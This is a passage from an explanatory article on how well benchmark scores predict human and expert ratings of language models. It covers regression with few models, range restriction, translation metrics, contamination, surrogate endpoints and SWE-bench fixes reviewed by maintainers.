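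The study's claim about underlying abilities has a similar weakness. Schaeffer and colleagues applied singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of numbers into independent patterns, to their table of correlations. They found three non-zero singular values and concluded that three underlying dimensions capture most of the variation. However, Pearson correlations across four models allow at most three non-zero values, and random scores would also have produced three. The limit arises because the calculation subtracts each benchmark's mean, so the four deviations must add up to zero and any three of them determine the fourth. The relative sizes of the values are still informative, since one large value and two small ones would mean that most scores rise and fall together.

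### How 150 benchmarks can predict from three models

Schaeffer and colleagues then used the benchmarks to predict the ratings. For each human category they fitted a linear regression, in which the predicted rating is a constant plus a weighted sum of the benchmark scores:

rating = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here k was about 150. The researchers tested the formula with leave-one-out cross-validation, also called leave-one-model-out testing. They fitted the weights to three of the four models, predicted the rating of the fourth, and repeated this until they had predicted each model's rating once.

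Three models give three equations, too few to determine 150 weights. Infinitely many sets of weights reproduce the three known ratings exactly, and they can give very different predictions for the fourth. The usual remedy is to choose the minimum-norm solution, the set of weights that fits with the smallest sum of squares. Schaeffer and colleagues do not say which solution they used, but standard least-squares software returns this one.

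An invented example with two benchmarks shows why the choice matters:

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Human rating (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 50 | 0.30 |
| Medium | 50 | 60 | 0.40 |
| Large | 60 | 70 | 0.50 |

Each step up adds 10 points on both benchmarks and 0.10 to the rating, so any two weights that add up to 0.01 fit perfectly. One solution puts a weight of 0.01 on benchmark 1 and ignores benchmark 2. Another uses weights of 0.5 and −0.49. The minimum-norm solution gives each benchmark a weight of 0.005.

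If a new model scores 70 and 80, continuing the pattern, all three solutions predict a rating of 0.60. If it scores 70 and 90, the solution that ignores benchmark 2 still predicts 0.60, and the minimum-norm solution predicts 0.65. The solution with weights of 0.5 and −0.49 predicts −4.30, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. Small weights limit how much the prediction changes when the benchmarks stop moving together.

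With 150 benchmarks that rise and fall together, the minimum-norm solution gives each a weight of 0.01/150. A 10-point gain on all of them still adds 0.10 to the prediction, but a chance 10-point gain on one adds only about 0.0007. The regression behaves almost exactly like an average of the benchmarks, which is why it can make sensible predictions despite having far more weights than models.

If people had rated the large model 0.47 instead of 0.50, no weights could fit all three ratings while the benchmarks rose exactly in step. Real benchmark scores deviate a little from the common trend, and with 150 benchmarks, the regression can always fit the ratings by weighting those deviations. Some of the deviations are noise, which then affects the prediction for the next model.

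The same calculation is a weighted average of the three known ratings. For the new model that scores 70 and 80, the weights are −2/3 for the small model, 1/3 for the medium one and 4/3 for the large one, which again gives 0.60. The benchmark scores affect the prediction only through these weights, which depend on where the new model lies relative to the others. In a family of models that differ mostly in size, the number of parameters might locate the new model just as well.

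### Whether the benchmarks added anything

Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the predicted ratings against the actual ones, and most were close. But the plots combine many categories of human evaluation, so a simpler method could also have done well. For example, if people liked the poetry and disliked the code from all four sizes of Llama 2, averaging the poetry ratings of three models would predict the fourth's. Doing this for each category would put most points near the line where predicted and actual ratings match, without using any benchmarks. A regression has to be more accurate than these averages to show that it can predict how the models differ.

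A prediction from benchmarks should also beat a prediction from model size. An appendix to the study plots the human ratings and benchmark scores against training computation, which is roughly proportional to size for these four models. It doesn't include predictions from size alone, so the study doesn't show whether 150 benchmarks predict better than size, which the developer knew before training. Benchmarks have a clearer advantage when comparing models from different companies, because companies train in different ways and often keep the number of parameters secret. A study of one model family can't measure that advantage.

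The four rounds of testing also differ in difficulty. When the left-out model has 13 or 34 billion parameters, the regression can place it between a smaller and a larger one. Only the round that leaves out the 70-billion-parameter model tests whether the regression can predict beyond the largest model in the calibration set, as a developer would need it to for a new and stronger model.

Schaeffer and colleagues warn against over-interpreting the result, because the sample is small and the relation may not be linear. They also decline to draw strong conclusions about which benchmarks matter most. They think that more models and more human ratings could make such predictions highly accurate.

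The annotators judged answers to everyday questions, and the study did not assign legal answers to lawyers or medical ones to doctors. Even if the formula had predicted these annotators' preferences perfectly, we would have learned little about whether it could predict a specialist's judgment.

### Voice assistants from several companies

Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, ran a similar test on models that differ in more than size. They scored 18 large audio models, which take spoken input, on 40 tasks with almost 16,000 test items in total. They also recruited 776 native English speakers in the United States to rate seven of these models. Each person talked to one model for ten minutes and rated the conversation on a six-point scale. Some chatted freely, while others had a goal or asked the model to do something, such as book a flight.

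The average benchmark score had a Pearson correlation of 0.851 with overall satisfaction. Because there were only seven models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 0.27 to 0.98. Without Ultravox, which came last on both measures, the correlation drops to about 0.72 because the remaining models cover a narrower range.

The last column below gives the share of steps that each model completed when people asked it to use tools such as a calendar:

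| Model | Satisfaction (out of 6) | Benchmark score | Tool steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 4.98 | 0.575 | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.66 | 0.589 | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini with separate speech software | 4.51 | 0.498 | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 4.21 | 0.575 | 36.6% |
| Voxtral Small | 3.98 | 0.507 | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio | 3.69 | 0.466 | 55.7% |
| Ultravox | 3.34 | 0.384 | 30.1% |

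The seven models form 21 pairs, and the benchmark ranks 17 of them in the same order as users did. In the other four, the benchmark scores Gemini above GPT-4o-audio, but users preferred GPT-4o-audio. It gives GPT-4o-audio and Qwen3-Omni nearly the same score, but users rated them 0.77 points apart. It also scores GPT-4o-mini below both Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral, but users rated it above both. Of these four pairs, only GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Omni have user ratings close enough that noise could easily explain the difference.

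Gan and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks don't measure conversational style. Of 621 comments from dissatisfied users, 42.8% mentioned robotic or unnatural speech and 17.2% mentioned answers that were too long, while only 8.7% mentioned poor speech recognition. Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral drew more complaints about length than most. But style can't explain everything, because GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of complaints about robotic speech and still beat both of them. It also completed far more of its tool tasks. Tool tasks made up 40% of the conversations, whereas the benchmark score gives each of its 40 tasks equal weight. The benchmark may therefore have tested the right abilities but weighted them wrongly. A regression could correct the weights, but it couldn't account for a quality that none of the tasks measures.

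### Why a correlation of 0.978 is too high

To learn better weights, Gan and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. This keeps the weights smaller but fits the known ratings slightly less well. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the result approaches the minimum-norm solution. They applied ridge regression to all the test items and to selected subsets. For subsets of 50 items or more, they grouped items with similar wording, sound and results, and took one from each group. The correlation with human satisfaction rose to 0.978 with 100 selected items, compared with 0.949 with the full benchmark.

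These figures come from an unusual version of leave-one-model-out testing. In each of seven rounds, Gan and colleagues fitted the regression to six models, predicted the ratings of all seven, and correlated those predictions with the actual ratings. They then averaged the seven correlations. Six of the seven predictions in each round were therefore for models used to fit the regression.

The table above shows how much this helps. A method that memorized the six known ratings and gave the left-out model their average would have a mean correlation of about 0.91 across the seven rounds, despite using no information about the left-out model. That is higher than the benchmark's 0.851 without any training on the ratings.

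Gan and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol inflates the absolute figures, and say they used it to compare ways of choosing items. In an appendix they report a fairer test. They fitted the regression to five models, predicted the two others, and checked whether it put those two in the right order. They did this for all 21 pairs:

| Items used | Correct order, plain score | Correct order, after regression |
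|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 81.0% | 85.7% |
| 100 selected items | 82.8% | 88.3% |
| 100 random items | 83.0% | 75.7% |

Guessing would get 50%. For the selected items, regression adds 5.5 percentage points, or slightly more than one of the 21 pairs. Regression on random items did worse than no regression, probably because it fit noise in the scores of five models. The 21 pairs also come from the same seven models, so one unusual model affects six pairs.

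Using only the 100 selected items saves money. Running the full benchmark on all 18 models took about 1,520 GPU hours and $2,400 in API fees. The selected items rank the rated models at least as well as the full benchmark does. The evidence that regression improves the prediction further is much weaker.

### The skills behind an Arena rating

Arena, the voting site, has human ratings for many more models. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 language models on 44 tasks, and 13 of those models also had Arena ratings. For those 13, the average task score had a Spearman correlation of about 0.86 with the Arena rating, without any fitting. That figure isn't directly comparable with the Pearson correlations for the audio models.

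A few tasks account for much of this agreement. HotpotQA, whose questions require a model to combine facts from two Wikipedia articles, reached about 0.97 alone. Maimon and colleagues found it by searching 44 tasks for the best match, so it would probably do less well on new models. They also used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to grade tasks with written answers, so part of the agreement may reflect that model's judgement, which a comparison with stored answers would not capture.

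Maimon and colleagues wanted to know which abilities the 44 tasks have in common. They used factor analysis, a method that psychologists developed to explain many test results by a few hidden traits. It looks for groups of tasks on which the same models do well, and gives each model a score for each group. They found eight groups, which they call skills:

| Skill | Spearman correlation with Arena rating |
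|---|---|
| General language understanding | 0.70 |
| Specialized knowledge, such as medicine and law | 0.65 |
| Reading long documents | 0.42 |
| Social and ethical judgement | 0.39 |
| Graduate-level reasoning | 0.29 |
| Truthful instruction following | 0.25 |
| Precision and faithfulness to a source | 0.12 |
| Entailment and bias | −0.81 |

With 13 models, a correlation must be at least about 0.55 to be significant at the 5% level. Only the skills of general understanding, specialized knowledge, and entailment and bias reach that threshold. The average of the eight skill scores had a correlation of 0.73 with Arena ratings. The plain average of the tasks predicted the ratings better, so the skills are more useful for explaining why benchmarks agree with the ratings than for improving that agreement.

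The strongest relation is the negative one. Entailment tasks test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and the bias task checks whether it relies on social stereotypes. Maimon and colleagues propose that models that do well on these tasks give cautious, rigid answers that voters find less helpful. That may be true, but the tasks record whether a model chose the right option, not how it phrases a reply, so testing the idea would require comparing the models' actual Arena replies. The result also differs from the negative correlations for Llama 2, which concerned people's preferences on safety and adversarial prompts, whereas an Arena rating combines votes on whatever visitors ask.

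Maimon and colleagues attribute the low figures for precision and graduate-level reasoning to what voters can easily see. In their view, fluency and confidence are obvious, while checking a number or a chain of reasoning takes work. The method may also contribute, because it assumes that the skills are uncorrelated, so each skill score reflects only what the other skills don't account for. GSM8K, one of the tasks that define precision, followed the Arena ratings closely even though the precision score did not.

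Expert evaluators presumably care a lot about precision and advanced reasoning. Weights tuned to match Arena votes could therefore be wrong for predicting expert ratings, even if the benchmarks cover what experts look for.

### Choosing a formula because it matches

*Chatbot Arena Estimate* (Spangher, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap substitute for Arena ratings that Google developed for internal use. It uses mostly multiple-choice questions to score models separately on factual knowledge, problem solving and sensitivity to social bias, then merges these scores into one. Across about 14 models, the combined score had a reported Pearson correlation of 0.92 with Arena ratings, compared with 0.77 for MMLU.

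Spangher and colleagues used Arena ratings to choose their method, although the method itself contains no regression on them. They tried several ways of combining the scores and kept the one that correlated best with Arena, then reported that correlation for what appear to be the same models. A fair test would need models that played no part in the choice. The reported p-values are also consistent with about nine models for the first correlation and 12 for the second, so the two correlations may not cover the same models. Even if they do, a dozen models are too few to show that one correlation is really higher than the other.

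A formula can gain this kind of advantage from any choice a researcher makes, such as picking HotpotQA from 44 tasks or picking the subset size with the highest correlation. Cross-validation removes the advantage only if the researcher repeats every such choice in each round without using the left-out model's rating.

### Fitting on thousands of models

Most of these difficulties would shrink if the calibration set were much larger. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) used 4,364 of the 4,576 models with question-by-question results on a public leaderboard. They gave each of about 21,000 benchmark questions its own weight.

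Their method learns from the order of the models and ignores how far apart the ratings are. Each model's score s is the weighted sum of its results on the questions. For every pair in which model i should rank above model j, the method adds a penalty of

log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

The penalty is about 0.13 if the better model is ahead by 2 and about 2.13 if it is behind by 2. The method adjusts the weights to minimize the total penalty, so questions that separate preferred models from the rest get more weight.

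Gutierrez and colleagues learned the weights from small and medium-sized models and tested them on models with at least 70 billion parameters. This is closer to what a developer needs than most of the Llama 2 rounds, because every test model was larger than the models used to learn the weights. When the target was helpfulness, the learned weights raised the benchmarks' Spearman correlation with the target ranking from 0.15 to 0.71. The single task that best matched the target reached 0.49, so the gain came from more than picking out one good benchmark. This result required about 1,000 models, although 20 were enough in an experiment that chose them with hindsight.

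Gutierrez and colleagues simulated human ratings of those thousands of models by using reward models to score each language model's answers to a set of instructions. The reward models for the helpfulness target were trained on human ratings, but those for the honesty target were trained on GPT-4's preferences. So the study shows that benchmark questions can predict another automatic score for larger models, but not whether they would predict people's ratings equally well.

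The choice of reward model also made a large difference. With another reward model meant to measure helpfulness, the correlation on the largest models was 0.33 instead of 0.71, and the best single task reached 0.31. The two reward models evidently rank the same language models differently, and a developer without human ratings could not know which ranking to aim for.

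## Why the relation can weaken among stronger models

Developers mostly want predicted ratings for their newest and strongest models, but the calibration set consists of older models, many of them weaker. A benchmark that follows human ratings closely across that whole set may follow them poorly among the best few models, even if neither the benchmark nor the raters have changed.

### When the models are nearly alike

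Suppose benchmark scores and human ratings have a linear relation across a wide range of models, with a correlation of r and the same amount of scatter around the line at every level. If the ratings are scaled to have a variance of 1, the benchmark accounts for r² of that variance and everything else accounts for 1 − r².

Now keep only models with similar benchmark scores, so that the spread of scores is a fraction u of what it was. The part due to the benchmark shrinks to r²u², while the rest stays at 1 − r². The new correlation is the square root of the benchmark's share of the total:

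r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Statisticians call this effect range restriction. If r is 0.9 and u is 0.3, the top of the fraction is 0.27 and the bottom is √0.263, or about 0.51, so the correlation drops to about 0.53. Even a very good predictor suffers when the models are close enough:

| Correlation across all models | u = 0.5 | u = 0.3 | u = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
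| 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

The predictions are no less accurate than before. If ratings across all models have a standard deviation of one point, a benchmark with a correlation of 0.9 predicts them with a typical error of 0.44 points, and the error is the same among the similar models. But the ratings of those models have a standard deviation of only 0.51 points, so the error is almost as large as the differences the developer wants to detect. A lower correlation among leading models is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark has stopped measuring something useful, but it is a good reason not to use the benchmark to choose between those models.

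Saturation is the extreme case. As u approaches zero, so does r′, and if every leading model scores 100%, the formula predicts the same rating for all of them. Saturation can also weaken the relation more than the equation predicts, because the equation assumes that models with similar scores are similar in what the benchmark measures. At the ceiling, models may differ a lot in that ability and still get nearly the same score. The small differences in score that remain are mostly noise. On a 200-question test, a model that gets 97% right has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so a rival's score of 98% is very weak evidence that the rival is better.

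A comparison with a fixed opponent can saturate in the same way. In Arena-Hard, an automatic grader compares each model's replies with those of a single model, called the anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as anchors. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts could not separate the other models. With o3 as the anchor, the ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.324 with Arena's human ranking, compared with 0.480 for the average anchor and 0.581 for the best. This means it put about 66% of the pairs of models in the same order as human voters did, compared with 79% for the best anchor.

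Some of that gap may be chance, since the ranking covered only 22 models. But o3 also came last when Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared each anchor's ranking with one based on every possible pairing, and anchors at the weak end also did poorly. The researchers recommend a mediocre anchor, which some models beat and others don't.

### What happened to translation metrics

Machine translation has the longest record of automatic scores becoming less reliable for the best systems. WMT, the annual translation competition mentioned earlier, also tests how well automatic metrics agree with human scores. For years the standard metric was BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a machine translation shares with a human one.

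BLEU had a Pearson correlation of 0.969 with human scores across all the English–German systems in 2019. When Ma, Wei and colleagues (2019) recalculated it for only the best systems in *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task*, it was below 0.5 among the top ten and negative among the top six and the top four. Much of the original correlation came from one system so much worse than the rest that almost any metric would score it lowest. Ma and colleagues concluded that, if the human scores were sound, BLEU was no longer reliable for judging the best systems.

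Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, examined the same data and doubted that the systems' strength caused the decline in correlation, which appeared in only seven of the 18 language pairs. Among the best systems, the correlation fell for English–Kazakh, where they were far from human quality, and rose for English–Chinese, where they were close to it.

Mathur and colleagues then moved a window of four neighboring systems from the bottom of each ranking to the top. For German–English, BLEU's correlation with human judgments was perfect for the systems ranked second to fifth but −1 for the top four. Those two groups share three systems, so replacing one system reversed the result. The researchers found the same instability at every level of quality and concluded that 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to show whether metrics get worse as systems get better.

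They considered outliers a more serious problem. When they removed the two English–Kazakh systems whose human scores were furthest from the rest, BLEU's correlation with human scores dropped from 0.85 to 0.58. For English–German, removing two outliers from the 22 systems lowered the correlation from 0.92 to −0.01 for YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation directly with the source text.

These results are dated, since both the metrics and the systems have changed. By 2024, many of the competing systems were general language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. In *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024) had professional translators and trained raters mark errors in translations from the systems that scored best on automatic metrics. They excluded one system that was far behind the others and stopped using Pearson correlation.

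Their replacement, soft pairwise accuracy, accounts for how certain each ranking is. For every pair of systems, it computes one p-value from the human scores and another from the metric's scores, and gives the metric 1 minus the difference between them. If both sets of scores clearly favor the same system, the metric gets nearly 1. If the human scores show no clear difference but the metric's scores clearly favor one system, it gets about 0.5.

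| Metric | English–German | English–Spanish | Japanese–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET, trained on human ratings | 0.905 | 0.791 | 0.890 |
| COMET-22, trained on older human ratings | 0.879 | 0.778 | 0.813 |
| GEMBA-ESA, a prompted language model | 0.793 | 0.838 | 0.908 |
| BLEU | 0.736 | 0.512 | 0.740 |
| Control that sees only the source text | 0.406 | 0.580 | 0.546 |

The newer metrics did well even among strong systems, but BLEU did not, and for Spanish it scored lower than a control that didn't use the translations. The Spanish systems were also the closest together, with average error scores from 0.12 to 1.52, compared with 1.58 to 5.07 for German. This may partly explain why XCOMET and COMET-22 were least accurate for Spanish, although the Spanish raters were also a different group.

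*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models used as graders were the best at ranking translation systems that year. Translation researchers have so far kept automatic rankings useful for stronger systems, but they have done so by replacing the metrics and collecting new human ratings every year to check them.

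### Training towards the score

Developers also optimize for known tests, which can raise a score without an equal improvement in what people value. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* ranked the systems by automatic metrics before the human results were ready. It warned that this ranking might favor systems that use re-ranking, and that the human ranking would replace it.

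A translation system that uses re-ranking generates many candidate translations and keeps the one that an automatic metric scores highest. If a competition then uses a similar metric, the system gets credit for translations that the metric overrates as well as for translations that are better.

Suppose a metric's score is the true quality of a translation plus an independent error, each with a standard deviation of one point among the candidates. The metric's correlation with quality, r, is then about 0.71. If the system keeps the best-scoring of eight candidates, its score rises by 2.0 points on average but its quality rises by only 1.0, so half the gain in score is undeserved credit. In general, the gain in quality is r² times the gain in score. A rival that submits its first attempt gets no such credit, so the metric may rank it lower even if its translations are better. Human raters don't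 share the metric's errors, which is why *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) calls their evaluation more reliable.

Contamination, in which a model's training data include the benchmark's own questions, has a similar effect. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for it in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem's text, it reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen did not do this for any of the newer problems that it could not have seen in training.

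This may explain a result in *Spurious Rewards*, in which Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained that Qwen model by rewarding its answers at random. Such rewards teach no mathematics, yet its MATH-500 score rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 when they rewarded correct answers. They suggested that the training had strengthened useful habits the model already had, such as reasoning in computer code. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards produced a steady improvement.

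Neither team collected human ratings, so applying their math results to people's opinions is an inference. But a prediction formula that gave MATH-500 a positive weight would have predicted a higher rating for the model trained with random rewards, and there is no obvious reason people would have preferred that model's answers to new questions.

Inflated benchmark scores make predictions less accurate when some developers gain more than others from training towards the benchmark, or when the newest models gain more than those in the calibration set. If every developer gained five points, the calibration set would include those points and the formula would already account for them. Developers can also train towards human votes, which may inflate the rating too.

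### Predicting beyond the calibration set

Even with honest scores, a formula becomes less certain as the new model moves away from the models used to fit it. Suppose ten calibration models have an average benchmark score of 60, with a standard deviation of 10, and their ratings scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the line at a score x is

σ√(1/10 + (x − 60)²/900)

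This is 0.32σ at a score of 60 and 1.05σ at 90, more than three times as much. The calculation also assumes that the relation is still linear at 90, which is untested if no calibration model scored that high.

Such a line also can't predict a rating higher than the one it gives for a perfect benchmark score. If that rating is 5.5, it can't predict 6.5 for any later model, however much people like the model. And if new models can do something that none of the older ones could, such as work through a long task with software tools, the calibration set contains no information about how much people value that ability.

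A change in the kind of system being evaluated can be enough to change the relation between a benchmark and human judgment. BLEU's correlation with human scores for English and German was low for most of the years from 2006 to 2012. Mathur and colleagues suggest that this was because some strong competitors used hand-written rules, and such systems tended to get low BLEU scores. By 2016, few rule-based systems were left and people mostly preferred other systems, though BLEU itself had hardly changed.

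In *Bidimensional Leaderboards*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) found that most automatic metrics scored machine-written text higher than human-written text with the same human rating. They found this in translation, summaries and image captions, by modelling each automatic score as depending on the text's human rating, the test example and whether a machine had written the text. If a new model writes more like a skilled person than earlier models did, such a metric may underrate it. Kasai and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should keep updating metrics as models improve.

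COMET-22 is the best evidence that a relation learned from older systems can last. Its developers trained it mainly on human ratings from the competitions of 2017 to 2019. Five years later, it was still much better than BLEU at ranking systems that included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, as the table above shows. However, COMET-22 takes each translation as input, so its scores can reflect a new model's actual output, whereas a model-level prediction uses only benchmark scores.

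Trained metrics had more trouble with unfamiliar material. In 2024, GEMBA-ESA did better than XCOMET, a trained metric, for Spanish and Chinese but worse for German. Freitag and colleagues point out that the Spanish and Chinese language pairs were new to the competition, so metrics could not be trained on earlier ratings for them.

The 2025 test used longer and harder texts and added many new languages. Three metrics that had never been trained on human ratings outranked the trained ones that had recently done well at scoring individual segments. One of the three was chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and say it needs more analysis. The choice of texts may have contributed, because people rated only the half of the texts on which the systems' translations differed most, as measured by chrF.

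Few studies have run the same test with human ratings of chatbots. Gutierrez and colleagues came close by testing their weights on larger models, but their ratings came from reward models.

### Whether raising the score raises the rating

A developer who uses a benchmark to guide training has to know whether a change that raises the score will also raise the human rating. A strong correlation across models does not guarantee that it will. In the Llama 2 study, for example, benchmark scores and most human ratings both rose with model size. A developer who raised a small model's score by training it on multiple-choice questions would still have no reason to expect people to like its letters more.

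Medical researchers have the same problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements such as blood pressure that stand in for outcomes such as death. After a heart attack, patients with many irregular extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs saved lives. It admitted only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, then randomly assigned them to continue treatment or take a placebo. Two of the drugs tested, encainide and flecainide, had suppressed the extra beats, but 63 of the 755 patients who stayed on them died over an average of about ten months, more than double the rate on placebo (26 of 743).

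In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate would need to satisfy. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the true outcome, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. The hardest condition is that, once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment. Encainide and flecainide failed this condition because patients whose extra beats had been suppressed were more likely to die if they kept taking the drug.

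For a language model, T is the human rating, S is the benchmark score and Z is a change in training. The condition means that two versions with the same score should have the same expected rating, whichever change produced the score. Contamination violates the condition because a version that scored 80% by memorizing answers will probably get lower human ratings than one that earned the same score by learning the subject. A benchmark may also meet the condition for one change, such as more training data, but fail it for another, such as training the model to give shorter answers.

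To test whether a benchmark can stand in for human ratings, a developer could make many separate changes to a model, have people rate it before and after each one, and check whether the changes in benchmark score match the changes in rating. Mathur and colleagues did something similar with 1,362 pairs of translation systems from 2019, although most pairs were different systems rather than two versions of one. Researchers often published gains of one or two BLEU points, but differences of that size matched a real improvement in human ratings only about half the time. Among pairs three to five points apart, about a quarter were of similar quality according to the human scores.

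Using several metrics together would have helped less than one might hope, because when at least one of the five metrics made a wrong decision, all five made it more than half the time.

### General ability and harder tests

Benchmark scores can still be useful for comparing stronger models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and a formula can rely on that general ability even if individual scores are unreliable. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*, found that a single component accounted for about 80% of the variation in a set of standard benchmark scores across dozens of open models. Curves fitted to weaker models also predicted fairly well how stronger ones would do on other, more complex tasks. Those tasks were scored automatically, so the result shows that extrapolation to stronger models can work, but it supports only part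 of the step from benchmark scores to human ratings.

General ability explains less of the variance among the strongest models because they differ less in it, an effect called range restriction. Suppose general ability accounts for 80% of the variance across all models, and its standard deviation among the strongest models is only 30% as large. Its contribution to the variance then falls from 0.8 to 0.072 (0.8 × 0.3²), while the other 0.2 stays the same. General ability would account for about 26% of the variance among the strongest models, and particular strengths, training methods and noise would account for the rest.

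Harder tests can restore some of the spread in strong models' scores. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built MMLU-Pro, a version of the MMLU exam with harder questions and up to ten answer options instead of four. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were about one percentage point apart on MMLU and about nine apart on MMLU-Pro.

Translation researchers have also adopted harder tests. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) call for an end to easy test sets in the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, and the organizers chose that year's texts with a program that estimates difficulty. Harder texts make differences between systems easier to see, but an average score on unusually hard texts may not match what people think of a system's everyday work.

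A harder benchmark also needs a new formula for predicting human ratings, since 60% on the new test means something different from 60% on the old one. To fit the formula, the developer can run the new benchmark on models that people have already rated. But if the test is hard enough to separate the leaders, most of those older models may score close to zero, and models that all score zero are as useless for calibration as models that all score 100%. In that case, the developer has to pay people to rate more of the strong models.

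## Where benchmark scores and expert judgement have been compared

Few studies have fitted a formula to expert ratings. Researchers have more often checked benchmark scores directly against expert judgement.

Benchmark scores can give the wrong level (how good a model is), the wrong ranking of several models, or the wrong trend (how fast models improve). A wrong level matters least for prediction, because a fitted formula can correct an error that all the models share, but not one that differs between models with the same score or grows with each generation.

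### Software

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks described earlier, counts a model's fix as correct if it passes automatic tests. In a real project, the maintainers, who decide which changes enter the code, also read the fix. They may reject it because it is hard to follow or breaks something the tests don't cover.

The most direct evidence on this difference comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 changes, 265 of which had passed the tests, that five models had written for 95 tasks. For each change, they decided whether they would merge it into the project and, if not, gave their main reason. Nobody told them who had written it, though they may sometimes have been able to tell from the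 style.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so the researchers mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. The researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an acceptance rate of 34% became a score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that the maintainers accepted their work on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

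The tests clearly overstated the level, but the adjustment rests on 47 changes, so the size of the overstatement is less certain. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points.

The evidence that the gap is widening is much weaker. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5 and kept only models that had led the benchmark at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap widened in two of the projects but seemed to narrow in the third. Five models are too few to establish whether it is widening overall. If it is, a formula fitted to older models will overestimate the acceptance rate of new ones.

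The ranking may also have changed. The researchers estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time:

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
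| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Three of the ten pairs of models swap places and one becomes a tie. These estimates are unstable because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length. But GPT-5's fall fits the maintainers' comments, which criticized the quality of its code much more than that of the Claude models' code. A formula that used only the test score could not have accounted for this difference.

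The models had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, so the gap doesn't show the limit of what the models can do.

Some of the tests also reject correct fixes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often wrote them to check one specific change. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". But when the maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, they found a valid change on only one task. The sample was not random, but correcting for the error rate it suggests barely changed the results.

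### Medicine

Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks mentioned earlier, also worked with physicians on a trial of medical advice (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*). The researchers gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom short stories about someone with symptoms and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source the participant would normally use, and scored the answers against those of physicians.

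| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | less than 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group. Some left out symptoms the model needed, and others did not pick the right suggestion from several.

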